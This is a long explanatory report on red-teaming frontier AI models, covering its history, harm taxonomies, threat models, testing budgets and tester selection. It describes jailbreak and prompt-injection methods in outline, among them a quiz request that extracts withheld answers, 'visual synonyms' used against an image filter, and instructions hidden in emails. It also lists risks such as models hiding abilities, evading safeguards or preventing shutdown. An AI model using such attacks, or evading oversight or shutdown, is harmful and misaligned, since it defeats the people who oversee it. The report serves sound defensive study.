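# Red-teaming frontier AI models: choosing harms, eliciting them and acting on the results

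## What AI red-teaming is and where it came from

In red-teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully, so that the developer or an outside judge can learn how it fails, ideally before the public does. The large AI companies red-team their models before release and often again afterwards. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a since-revoked executive order, signed by US President Joe Biden in October 2023, which defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods.

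A red-teaming exercise has five parts: a goal, an attempt, a response, a judgment and a report. Suppose a library runs a chatbot that recommends crime novels, and has told it never to reveal the murderer. The goal is to find out whether a reader can get the name out of it anyway. The red-teamer first asks for the name directly, and the chatbot declines to answer. She then asks it to write a quiz for a book club, with an answer key, and the response includes the murderer's name as one of the answers. Someone now has to judge whether this breaks the rule, given that a book club has presumably read the book. If it does, the report records the exact wording, the version of the chatbot, the number of tries and how much the failure matters, so that the library's engineers can reproduce the fault and work on it.

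The library's instruction is a *safeguard*, meaning any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. A commercial model's safeguards include refusals the developer trained into it, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on user accounts. The quiz request is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The modern practice took shape during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions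 an older case of an institution appointing its own critic, the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood.

Computer security adopted the idea gradually. Infosec Institute's *The history of penetration testing* places the first "tiger teams", groups that tested whether computer systems could resist attack, in the late 1960s. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) described the available techniques as "quite primitive", little more than reading a system's code by hand to find holes. That same year the US Air Force published a vulnerability analysis of Multics, an early shared operating system. Karger and Schell revisited the analysis decades later in *Thirty Years Later* for its relevance to contemporary security. Majumdar and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency had red teams for classified systems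 in the 1980s. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice spread through the American government. By the early 2010s, companies that used to threaten outside hackers were paying them for the flaws they reported.

Security testers first treated AI as another kind of software to break. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team initially looked for conventional security holes and for ways to fool classifiers, the models that sort inputs into categories. As generative models spread, the team spent more of its time testing for harmful content.

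Red-teaming a chatbot differs from red-teaming a computer network. Breaking into a network takes technical skill, but anyone who can type can attack a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often work as well as methods that require heavy computation and full access to the model's internals. Success is also harder to recognise. Red-teamers can tell whether they have obtained a password file, but whether a paragraph is hateful or advice is dangerous depends a good deal on who is reading. The harm may also fall on the user or a stranger, whereas network red teams worried mainly about losses to the organisation that hired them.

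Sinha, Grimes and colleagues point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that a flaw in conventional software usually comes from an isolated mistake, which a programmer can often fix with a small change to the code. AI models fail in ways that people did not predict and often cannot explain afterwards, and many of their best-known weaknesses have no fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, but they have made little progress in defending against them. So developers can rarely patch a flaw found in a language model. They retrain the model or add a filter, and then somebody has to attack it again.

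Researchers and security professionals disagree about whether testing AI models should be called red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is a branch of security red-teaming, because a real attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. They add that conventional computing also has unfixable flaws, such as the Spectre weakness in processors. Some security professionals dislike the broader use of the term, and one told Singh and colleagues that his community gets "salty" when people apply it to tests of fairness or ethics. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies test a model they have already built, when the original point of red-teaming was to question the plan. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 review of such exercises, found that they differ in their purpose (often a vague one), what they test, who does the testing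 and with what resources, and what decisions follow. It is therefore reasonable to ask any company that reports having red-teamed a model what exactly it did.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions marked in a fixed way, which makes it easy to compare models. A red-teamer instead reads each answer before choosing the next question. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. When a new model seemed unusually persuasive, their team connected it to speech software to test whether it could carry out a phone scam from start to finish. No existing dataset would have led them to try this. A red team's discoveries often become questions in the next benchmark.

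Penetration testing is closer to red-teaming, and even people in security confuse the two. A penetration tester systematically probes a particular target and measures what an attacker could exploit. A security red team, as Singh and colleagues describe it, examines the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. With language models, the clearest difference is what counts as a finding. A penetration tester usually tries to gain access to something off limits, while an AI red-teamer can find a serious problem, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, without gaining access to anything.

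Red-teaming also resembles content moderation, the work of judging what people post online. The two jobs deal with nearly the same categories of harm. Gillespie and colleagues list graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm and child abuse among the shared ones. One practitioner in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming for generative AI, described the work as "similar to the content moderators on the internet". But moderators decide whether existing material stays up, whereas red-teamers elicit the material themselves so that the developer can change the system that produces it.

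### Three questions a red team may have to answer

Some red-teaming tests what a model is able to do, including anything it does not show when simply asked. Bringing out that full ability is called *elicitation*, and safeguards such as refusals get in the way. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. According to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's staff taught the experts how to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the monitoring that runs on the public product.

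To test whether a model's safeguards hold, red-teamers need a version with the protections switched on. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Testers got past its block on sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the block before it deployed the system.

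Some red-teaming tests how a model behaves with ordinary users, when nobody is attacking it. When red-teamers tried the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Bullwinkel and colleagues have their testers play typical users as well as attackers, and Lama Ahmad of OpenAI also counted normal use as part of the job in the company's talk *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024). This is probably the least developed part of the field. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues. A tester can adopt an attacker's goal, but ordinary users have millions of goals, and the failure may occur in a conversation that no tester would think to stage.

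People often confuse the first two questions. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which grew out of a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. A model that gives no useful help with a dangerous task may have refused or may not know how, and only the second would be reassuring about a copy with the safeguards removed. CSET suggests that whenever testers are evaluating guardrails, they also test an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

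### Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022

When Anthropic began its red-teaming research in mid-2022, security testers had a large literature, but there were relatively few standards for language models, according to the company's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024). In Anthropic's first large exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks.

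Each worker chatted with an AI assistant under instructions to "make the AI behave badly". The researchers provided some example topics and a warning about upsetting material, but otherwise let workers choose what to try. Before starting, workers wrote a line describing their plan. After every message, the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave each attempt twice as many chances to catch a failure. The researchers also used the many resulting pairs to train a separate model that scores how harmless a reply is. After about four exchanges, the worker ended the conversation and rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each task consisted of five conversations.

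The worker chatted with one of twelve models, assigned at random, and did not know which. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and in four types. The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt of sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling: it drafted sixteen replies and showed the worker only the two with the best harmlessness scores. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model itself until its replies score well.

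On the automatic harmlessness score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, though the RLHF models matched them at the largest size. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the rejection-sampling models scored well partly by being evasive. The workers themselves rated roughly 35 percent of attacks as successful, and their ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

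The result about size is weaker than it first looks because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to raise the same score on which they improved. The human ratings avoid that problem but are noisy. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, and agreement among their ratings and the original worker's on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the question to yes or no.

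Another result has held my attention less in the literature than it deserves

In earlier work with fixed test sets, Anthropic had found that prompting a model with sample conversations was effective at reducing toxic output. But when red-teamers could adapt their attacks to the model's replies, the prompted models were about as easy to break as those without the prompt, which shows that a safeguard can fail against red-teamers even after it passes a benchmark.

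Ganguli and colleagues reported several gaps in their data. About 50 of the workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks, and a few workers reused a single template, swapping words in it. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released dataset had no attacks of that kind. The researchers also could not tell whether a worker who asked about explosives or drugs knew enough to judge the answer.

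### OpenAI's experts and GPT-4

OpenAI started its red-teaming exercise for GPT-4 by recruiting outside specialists in August 2022, the month the model finished training. Frontier Model Forum puts their number at 41. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "more than 50 experts", possibly because it counts everyone the company consulted. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

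The experts came mainly from these fields:

- fairness, alignment research, and trust and safety work in industry
- disinformation and misinformation
- chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity
- economics, law, education and healthcare
- human-computer interaction

The experts had access to early versions of GPT-4, including one that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but given few protections, and to later versions with safeguards still in development. This meant they could test both what GPT-4 could do and whether the new protections worked. OpenAI did not concentrate on the raw model, straight from its first stage of training, because the experts found it hard to use. OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It began with a guess about where the worst risks lay, had the experts probe there, changed the model or its policies, and tested again.

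Without its safeguards, GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models had. It could also help to identify private individuals when combined with outside data. Its hacking skills were not vastly better than earlier models'. OpenAI described its published examples as cherry-picked, so they show that failures could happen but not how often. The company also acknowledged that its selection of red-teamers was skewed. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and they probably favoured the risks that universities and AI firms already worried about.

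Microsoft was also testing GPT-4 at the same time. More than 20 of its specialists explored the model without added protections, and more than 50 later attacked Bing Chat, the search assistant built on it, in weekly sprints. The second group started with a list of known risks and found new ones, which appeared only once the model was part of a product.

### Who does the work in 2026

Developers' own teams do much of the red-teaming. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, using software to automate part of the work. Developers also contract experts. OpenAI set up a standing network of them in 2023, paid by the project and usually bound to confidentiality. Some members contribute as little as five hours a year. Specialist firms sell red-teaming as a service, and Gillespie and colleagues expect smaller developers to use these firms because they cannot afford their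 own teams.

Several governments, including those of Britain, the United States and Japan, have institutes for testing AI. Anthropic has argued that government agencies have much of the expertise needed to test for national security risks. Members of the public also take part in red-teaming. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful output from the leading language models, and the organisers had made the task technically easy enough for children to take part.

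## Choosing which harms to test for

Before anyone attacks a model, somebody has to decide which harms to look for. A chatbot accepts any text a person can type, so no team can test everything. "You can't make a judgment on an infinite amount of things," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Teams therefore use a *harm taxonomy*, an ordered list of kinds of harm, to plan the tests and later to sort the findings.

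Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, separates open-ended exercises, in which testers look for any harm, from targeted ones, which focus on a few. Targeted testing is easier to plan and judge, but it mostly finds harms the planners thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, faults the chipmaker NVIDIA for a similar limit. NVIDIA's policy allows for hazards found during red-teaming, but the reviewers thought this covered only hazards the company had already specified. They gave this part of the policy a score of 10 percent. They recommended open-ended red-teaming and, if it finds a new kind of risk, a fresh analysis of the other risks affected.

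### Where the ideas come from

The easiest place to find harms to test for is the developer's own rules. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers to attack its AI image features, it gave them about a hundred descriptions of pictures to try to produce, based on what its terms of service and community guidelines prohibit. A developer's policy on catastrophic risk may also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The red team then has to find out whether the model has reached one. Other harms come from the law, such as Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires services to treat some content as especially harmful to children, including pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

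Rules tend to lag behind products, so planners also look at what has already gone wrong. Google's AI Overviews, a search feature, once told people that eating rocks can be healthy, a mistake that probably no policy mentioned. Ofcom suggests reading users' complaints about earlier versions and checking incidents at other companies with similar products. A company that builds on another developer's model can ask that developer what its tests found.

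Outside experts and affected groups know things that a planner would not guess. If a social media platform wants to know whether its chatbot could show pornography to children, Ofcom recommends asking civil society groups how children come across such material online, including the paths that lead from innocent content to sexual content. Testers can then follow the same paths. Research on users shows what people do with the product. One auditor told Singh and colleagues that developers should imagine harms before release and study real users afterwards, because only studying users shows how often each harm occurs.

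When a model gains new features, red teams need to consider what harms those features could introduce. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), a conference talk, mentions that when GPT-4o gained audio and video, the company's red team had to assess whether the model could form a romantic relationship with a user. A list of harms written for text chatbots might easily have missed this one.

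A team can turn these sources into test ideas by imagining particular people using the product. Ofcom distinguishes ordinary use, deliberate misuse and attempts to get round a filter, and recommends writing *personas*, short descriptions of imaginary users, for these kinds of use. In its fictional example, a platform popular with children plans to test a chatbot for eating disorder content. One persona is a child who runs into such content while asking about exercise or celebrities. Another is a child who already has an eating disorder and searches for the content with code words. The two children would type very different things, so a filter that blocks the second child's searches might not protect the first.

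Planners can also ask about the system around the model. A security practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues starts by asking who made the model, what safeguards surround it and what it will be connected to. Planners often get the most new ideas from the last question, since a chatbot that can send email can do more kinds of damage than one confined to a browser window.

The law also prohibits some tests. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, so a company cannot test whether its model will produce them by asking for them. Ofcom passes on a suggestion from Thorn, a child safety organisation, which recommends testing separately whether the model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children, because a model that can do both can probably combine them.

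### From a harm to a threat model

"Eating disorders" is a topic, and a tester who receives only a topic has to invent the rest. A *threat model* fills in the rest by stating who might cause harm, by what route, with what resources and to whom. CSET, in a guide to red-teaming tools, treats it as the decision on which all the others depend, because it settles which tests are fair game and what counts as a harmful answer. The guide gives two threat models from real exercises. Sorted by actor, goal, route, resources and victim, they look like this:

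| | Company email assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An attacker who knows something about the assistant | An ordinary user with no legal training |
| Goal | To obtain the company's private data | To get help with a legal problem |
| Route | Hides instructions in an email, which the assistant follows | Asks for advice, believes a false answer and acts on it |
| Resources | An assistant that can read company data and send email | A chat window |
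| Victim | The company | The user, who may face fines or court sanctions |

The second case has no attacker. The user is also the victim, and she wants the chatbot to work. A tester would learn much more about the danger by asking plain questions about tenancy law and checking the answers than by trying to trick the chatbot.

CSET compares the choice to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker gives it personnel files. Lockpicks would hurt the smooth talker's chances, since an employee might notice them. Red-teaming software also suits some threats better than others. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker words an input so that the model disregards its earlier instructions. A team that runs Garak because it is convenient also adopts its threat model, which may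 not match the product.

Microsoft's AI red team describes its tests with a similar scheme, which it calls an ontology. It has five parts:

- The *system* is the model or application under test.
- The *actor* is the person the tester imitates, who may be a scammer or a typical user.
- The *tactics, techniques and procedures*, a phrase from computer security, describe how the attack works, from its broad stages down to the steps for repeating it.
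- The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- The *impact* is the harm that follows.

In the example of the library chatbot that gives away the murderer, the system is the chatbot and the actor is an impatient reader. Her technique is to ask for a quiz with an answer key. The weakness is that the chatbot guards against direct questions but not against requests for an answer key, and the impact is a spoiled novel. Recording the weakness separately from the impact is useful because one weakness can have several impacts. The same technique might get a patient's diagnosis out of a hospital's chatbot. The ontology has no separate entry for the victim or the actor's resources, so planners should add both.

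### Sixty combinations and 300 hours

The number of threat models grows quickly because each one combines an actor, a harm and a product surface. Suppose a company is about to add a voice mode and an email connection to its text chatbot. Its planners have chosen four actors (a teenager, an adult in distress, an office worker and a scammer) and five harms (encouragement of self-harm, sexual content, false medical advice, help with fraud and leaked private data). With three surfaces (text, voice and email), that makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. If the company has 300 tester-hours, it can spend 5 hours on each combination, or 20 hours on 15 of them and leave 45 untested.

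To compare the plans, suppose that every combination contains one failure and that a tester needs ten hours on average to find it, with the same chance of success in each hour. The probability of finding it within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is 39 percent for 5 hours and 86 percent for 20. The broad plan would find about 24 failures and the deep plan about 13. The broad plan does better because later hours on a combination add less, since the tester may already have found its failure.

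That result depends on testers starting at full speed, which they rarely do. If they need four hours to learn a surface and work out how the actor would behave, the broad plan leaves one hour to test each combination. Testers then find about 6 failures under the broad plan, compared with 12 under the deep plan.

Failures also differ in how much damage they do. Even if testers need no time to learn, the deep plan catches more of the expected damage once the 15 chosen combinations account for a little under half of it. This is a strong argument for depth if the planners know which combinations are most dangerous, but not if the product is new and they are guessing.

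The deep plan also makes a clean result more informative. Under the same assumptions, a five-hour test misses an existing failure 61 percent of the time, and a twenty-hour test misses it 14 percent of the time. A company that wants to tell the public that its voice mode is safe for people in distress therefore needs a test closer to twenty hours. But the deep plan provides no evidence about the other 45 combinations, and a launch may depend on one of them.

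A reasonable compromise is to test all 60 combinations for two hours each, which takes 120 hours. The planners can then use those results to pick the 15 that look worst and spend the remaining 180 hours on them, at 12 hours each. If two hours are too short to learn anything, they can merge combinations instead. For instance, where text and voice share a model and filters, a thorough test of one covers part of the other.

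Three hundred hours is a small budget, less than 40 working days. Ofcom estimated that its fictional eating disorder exercise, which covered one kind of harm on one chatbot, would take 143 person-days. About 43 of those would go on assembling the team, agreeing the scope and writing scenarios, before anyone entered a prompt.

### Ranking the combinations

The planners need a ranking to choose the 15. NVIDIA ranks hazards by severity, likelihood and controllability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 50 percent for this and said that it should also publish and explain its scores for probability and severity. Without the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ranked its hazards carefully or in the way that suited it.

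Severity covers how bad the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Likelihood is harder to judge because it means different things for different actors. For ordinary users, it is roughly how often the harm occurs. The auditor who spoke to Singh and colleagues argued that if nobody uses a model to make pictures of nurses, it matters less that all its nurses are white women. But an attacker looks for the rare case. One expert told Ofcom that companies are less inclined to fix a flaw that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, since ordinary users seldom get that far. A determined scammer might, and could then share the method.

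New combinations rank higher because nobody has evidence about them yet. A company that has tested text chat for false medical advice several times can rerun its old questions with little effort and save its testers for the new voice mode.

It is tempting to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them, but this can go badly wrong. A catastrophe with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5, while a common annoyance rated 2 and 4 scores 8 and so comes first. The numbers only put harms in order, and a harm rated 5 may be thousands of times worse than one rated 2. A safer method is to reserve hours for the most severe harms before ranking the rest. Four of the company's 60 combinations might then come out like this:

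| Combination | Severity | Likelihood | Novelty | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in distress, self-harm, voice | High | Medium | High | Test in depth |
| Scammer, leaked data, email | High | Medium | High | Test in depth |
| Office worker, false medical advice, text | Medium | High | Low | Rerun old questions |
| Teenager, help with fraud, email | Medium | Low | High | Short test only |

Reasonable people would rate some of these differently, so the planners should write down the reasons for their ratings. They should also list whatever they decide not to test, or readers of the final report may assume it was tested and no problems were found.

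### Borrowed definitions of harm

A team can avoid much of this work by downloading test prompts that somebody else wrote, but it then adopts that person's ideas about harm as well. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They invited 76 people who had released or used public red-teaming datasets and interviewed 22 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had made their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All 22 had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so we can learn more from the study about the makers of public test data than about the red teams inside large companies.

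Practitioners who reused a dataset usually inherited its definitions of harm. Two used AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Some took their definitions from software. One kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and whose responses were rated harmful by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Practitioners still made choices when reusing material. One of the two who used AdvBench filled most of his dataset with illegal suggestions, which he thought "most important and most straightforward", and gave less space to fake news about celebrities. He was ranking harms by severity, though only on the basis of his own opinion.

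A large dataset can also cover less than its size suggests. BeaverTails has more than 100 harmful actions, but the practitioner who used it found that most were the same action in different words. Practitioners sometimes fixed the problems they noticed. One removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with its definition of a violation. But practitioners rarely questioned the datasets' categories.

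People who built datasets from scratch had to choose the categories themselves. A team studying social stigmas asked people about them and read the research, then kept only those that the team and people living in the United States considered reasonable to include.

Other researchers started with real conversations between people and chatbots. One fixed 22 categories before testing started, while another read what users had done and grouped it into six types of risk. Fixed categories make it easier to check that the tests cover what the researcher set out to study, but they can miss a harm that nobody expected. Categories drawn from the conversations can catch such a harm, but they depend on how one researcher interprets what users did.

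Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most of the 22 practitioners they studied left out the circumstances in which harm occurs. Nineteen tested single questions and answers, although a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply after several innocent-looking exchanges. The practitioners also tended to imagine a generic user and seldom asked who would suffer the harm. One researcher could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Another asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether long phone use would damage his eyes. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin his sight, with a joke about going blind early, while the Chinese answer was not to worry and to carry on. A tester using a dataset with a single entry for "false medical advice" would not know which of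 these answers to look for.

None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. The researchers recommend that teams define harms together with specialists and the people at risk, and that they judge whole conversations. The researchers study human-computer interaction and, as you would expect, think their own field should help, but the gaps they found are clear from the practitioners' own accounts of their work.

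### The lists in current use

Developers and professional testers publish their own lists of harms, which differ mainly in how severe a harm must be to be included. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it poses meets all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

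OpenAI's three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has research categories for risks it understands less well. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these include the risk that a model can hide its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown.

The criteria explain much of what the policy leaves out. Racial bias in a hiring tool may be serious, but it is neither new nor instantaneous. It would be difficult to measure whether a chatbot slowly makes lonely people lonelier. OpenAI can still test for such harms outside this policy, as it did when it recruited fairness experts for GPT-4, but those harms don't count towards the policy's thresholds.

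The company has also changed which harms it tracks. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, included persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, expressing concerns. Thirteen months after the revision, the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This suggests that a law can lead a company to restore a harm it had dropped from its list.

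Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a wider range. Gray Swan is a company that tests other companies' models and runs public red-teaming competitions, and its site had results for 78 models in early December 2026. An older list, the AI Safety benchmark that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, has 13 categories and more than 43,000 prompts. The lists compare as follows:

| List | What it covers | What it leaves out |
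|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tracked categories | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Everyday harms such as bias, harassment and self-harm; persuasion |
| Gray Swan | Catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation, loss of control. General: security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction, bias | No separate area for nuclear or radiological weapons; security is not among the catastrophic risks |
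| MLCommons, 2024 | Thirteen categories, including hate, violent crime, suicide and child sexual exploitation | Images and speech, since it tests only text |
| Online Safety Act, primary priority content for children | Pornography, suicide, self-harm, eating disorders | Harms to adults, which other parts of the Act address |

A planner who copied any one of these lists would have a large gap. For example, neither OpenAI's tracked categories nor the Online Safety Act's category covers false legal advice, the danger in CSET's second threat model. Broad headings also need defining. "Harmful content" could mean almost anything, so Ofcom advises teams to write down examples of what does and does not qualify.

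### Whose harms count

Gillespie and colleagues object more to who writes the lists of harms than to any particular list. AI companies admit that their models will produce harmful content, but they seldom explain how they decide what is harmful or discuss whether their staff are the right people to judge. Red-teamers had to draw up "homegrown taxonomies" because companies were launching products before anyone had settled what counts as harmful. The work is also largely secret, so outsiders cannot argue about it.

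Gillespie and colleagues take their main evidence from the history of social media. The early platforms also relied on their own employees to say what was harmful, and their rule of thumb amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". The employees were much less varied than the users, and platforms often underestimated the harm to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat the mistake. They work at Microsoft Research but say they used no internal information, and they acknowledge that outsiders have few chances to study commercial red teams. Their argument is therefore an analogy, though a plausible one. The researchers who kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to people in the United States relied on a similarly narrow perspective, on a small scale.

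Singh and colleagues add that a few models now serve a huge range of countries and uses, so one company's judgment about harm applies across many of them. One practitioner they interviewed said, "We cannot really define for other people what is safe." The paper also borrows a distinction from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. A risk is *consentive* if people broadly agree on what it is and why it is dangerous, as with leaked private data, and *dissentive* if they disagree about its definition and how much it matters, as with unfairness.

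Google ran into a dissentive risk in February 2024. The company had been adding words about diversity to users' requests so that its Gemini model would not draw every chief executive as a white man. The model then drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Some critics objected to correcting for bias at all, while others thought a model should not repeat the biases of the past. A red team could have found the pictures before release, but it could not have resolved the disagreement over whether to correct for bias.

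There is still a good case for spending the scarcest testing hours on rare, catastrophic harms. They are mostly consentive, since almost nobody wants a chatbot to help with a biological weapon. Users and journalists will usually notice an offensive answer after the model is deployed, and the company can then respond, but nobody can take back a pathogen once it has been released.

The danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks has also become less remote. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, an unreleased model it was testing, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's policy, and that it could not rule this out. A company in that position has an obvious reason to put its best testers on cyberattacks first.

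This case is weakest in assuming that somebody will notice the smaller harms later. Complaints work best for people whom companies already listen to, and Gillespie and colleagues' examples from social media are largely about people whom companies didn't listen to. A small harm can also add up when millions of people use the same model. The two kinds of testing usually need different experts, such as virologists to judge advice on viruses and native speakers of Bengali to judge hate speech in that language, so they compete little for staff. They do compete for money, so it makes sense to give each a separate budget and not to rank a pandemic against a racial slur on the same scale.

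Several projects have tried to bring in more people. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which began in 2023, members of the public looked for innocent prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. One prompt asked for people eating fried chicken and watermelon, and the images repeated racist stereotypes of Black Americans. Someone unfamiliar with the stereotype would have had no reason to try that prompt. The organisers expected participants to disagree about which pictures were harmful, and argued that the analysis should account for this.

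The AI Democracy Projects asked state and local election officials, along with AI and election experts, to rate five models' answers to voting questions on bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. In the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and Black Tech Street combined red-teaming with a look at how AI might be used in important areas of Black life.

These events widen the range of people who find harms, but the organisers often still choose the categories. At DEF CON in 2023, participants worked from a list of 21 kinds of vulnerability. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines whether the wording of the task steers participants further. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become a transaction that mostly benefits the company.

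Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that the public gets to judge a finished model but has no say while the developer is building it. A company could partly address this by inviting election officials, patients or teenagers to help write the harm list while their objections might still change the product.

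## Choosing who tests

Once a company has decided which harms to test for, it needs people who can elicit those harms and recognise them. Few people are good at both. A hobbyist hacker might get a chatbot to write three pages about nerve agents without knowing whether the chemistry is right, while a chemist could check the chemistry but might give up after the first refusal.

Large exercises usually combine several kinds of tester. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company tested various versions of the filters with invited hackers, members of the public, two specialist firms (Haize Labs and Gray Swan) and the British government's AI institute.

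### What different testers find

| Tester | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Flaws that take early access or inside knowledge to reach | Attacks that don't fit their idea of how the model works |
| Domain specialists | Dangerous or false answers in their own field | Failures that take skill with prompts to elicit |
| Regional and language experts | Local slurs, code words and political sensitivities | Harms elsewhere |
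| Crowdworkers | Common failures, at low cost | Errors that only an expert would notice |
| People with lived experience of a harm | Replies that look innocent but hurt people like them | Technical attacks, and harms they haven't met |
| Specialist firms | Weaknesses to a wide range of known attacks | Problems outside the client's contract |
| Government institutes | National security risks | Everyday harms |
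| Contest entrants | Unusual jailbreaks | Anything that doesn't win a prize |

Most of the evidence for these differences comes from practitioners' experience. An experiment that gave the same model to different groups of testers would be more convincing.

Permanent staff can start work before outsiders have access, and they know the safeguards, but this knowledge can narrow their search. One researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for flaws in the training, and so fall into the traps the defenders have set. Another interviewee recalled a manager who told testers to avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. The manager was probably too optimistic, given how often simple tricks still work, and testers who followed this rule would not discover which documented attacks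 still worked.

Specialists can misjudge how people will use a product. The same study describes a company that asked psychologists to help with its therapy chatbot. Their questionnaires worked well in a clinic, but people became confused or impatient when a chatbot gave them the questionnaires, and the company had to shorten them. Ahmad and colleagues add that as models become more capable, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous, so fewer specialists will know enough.

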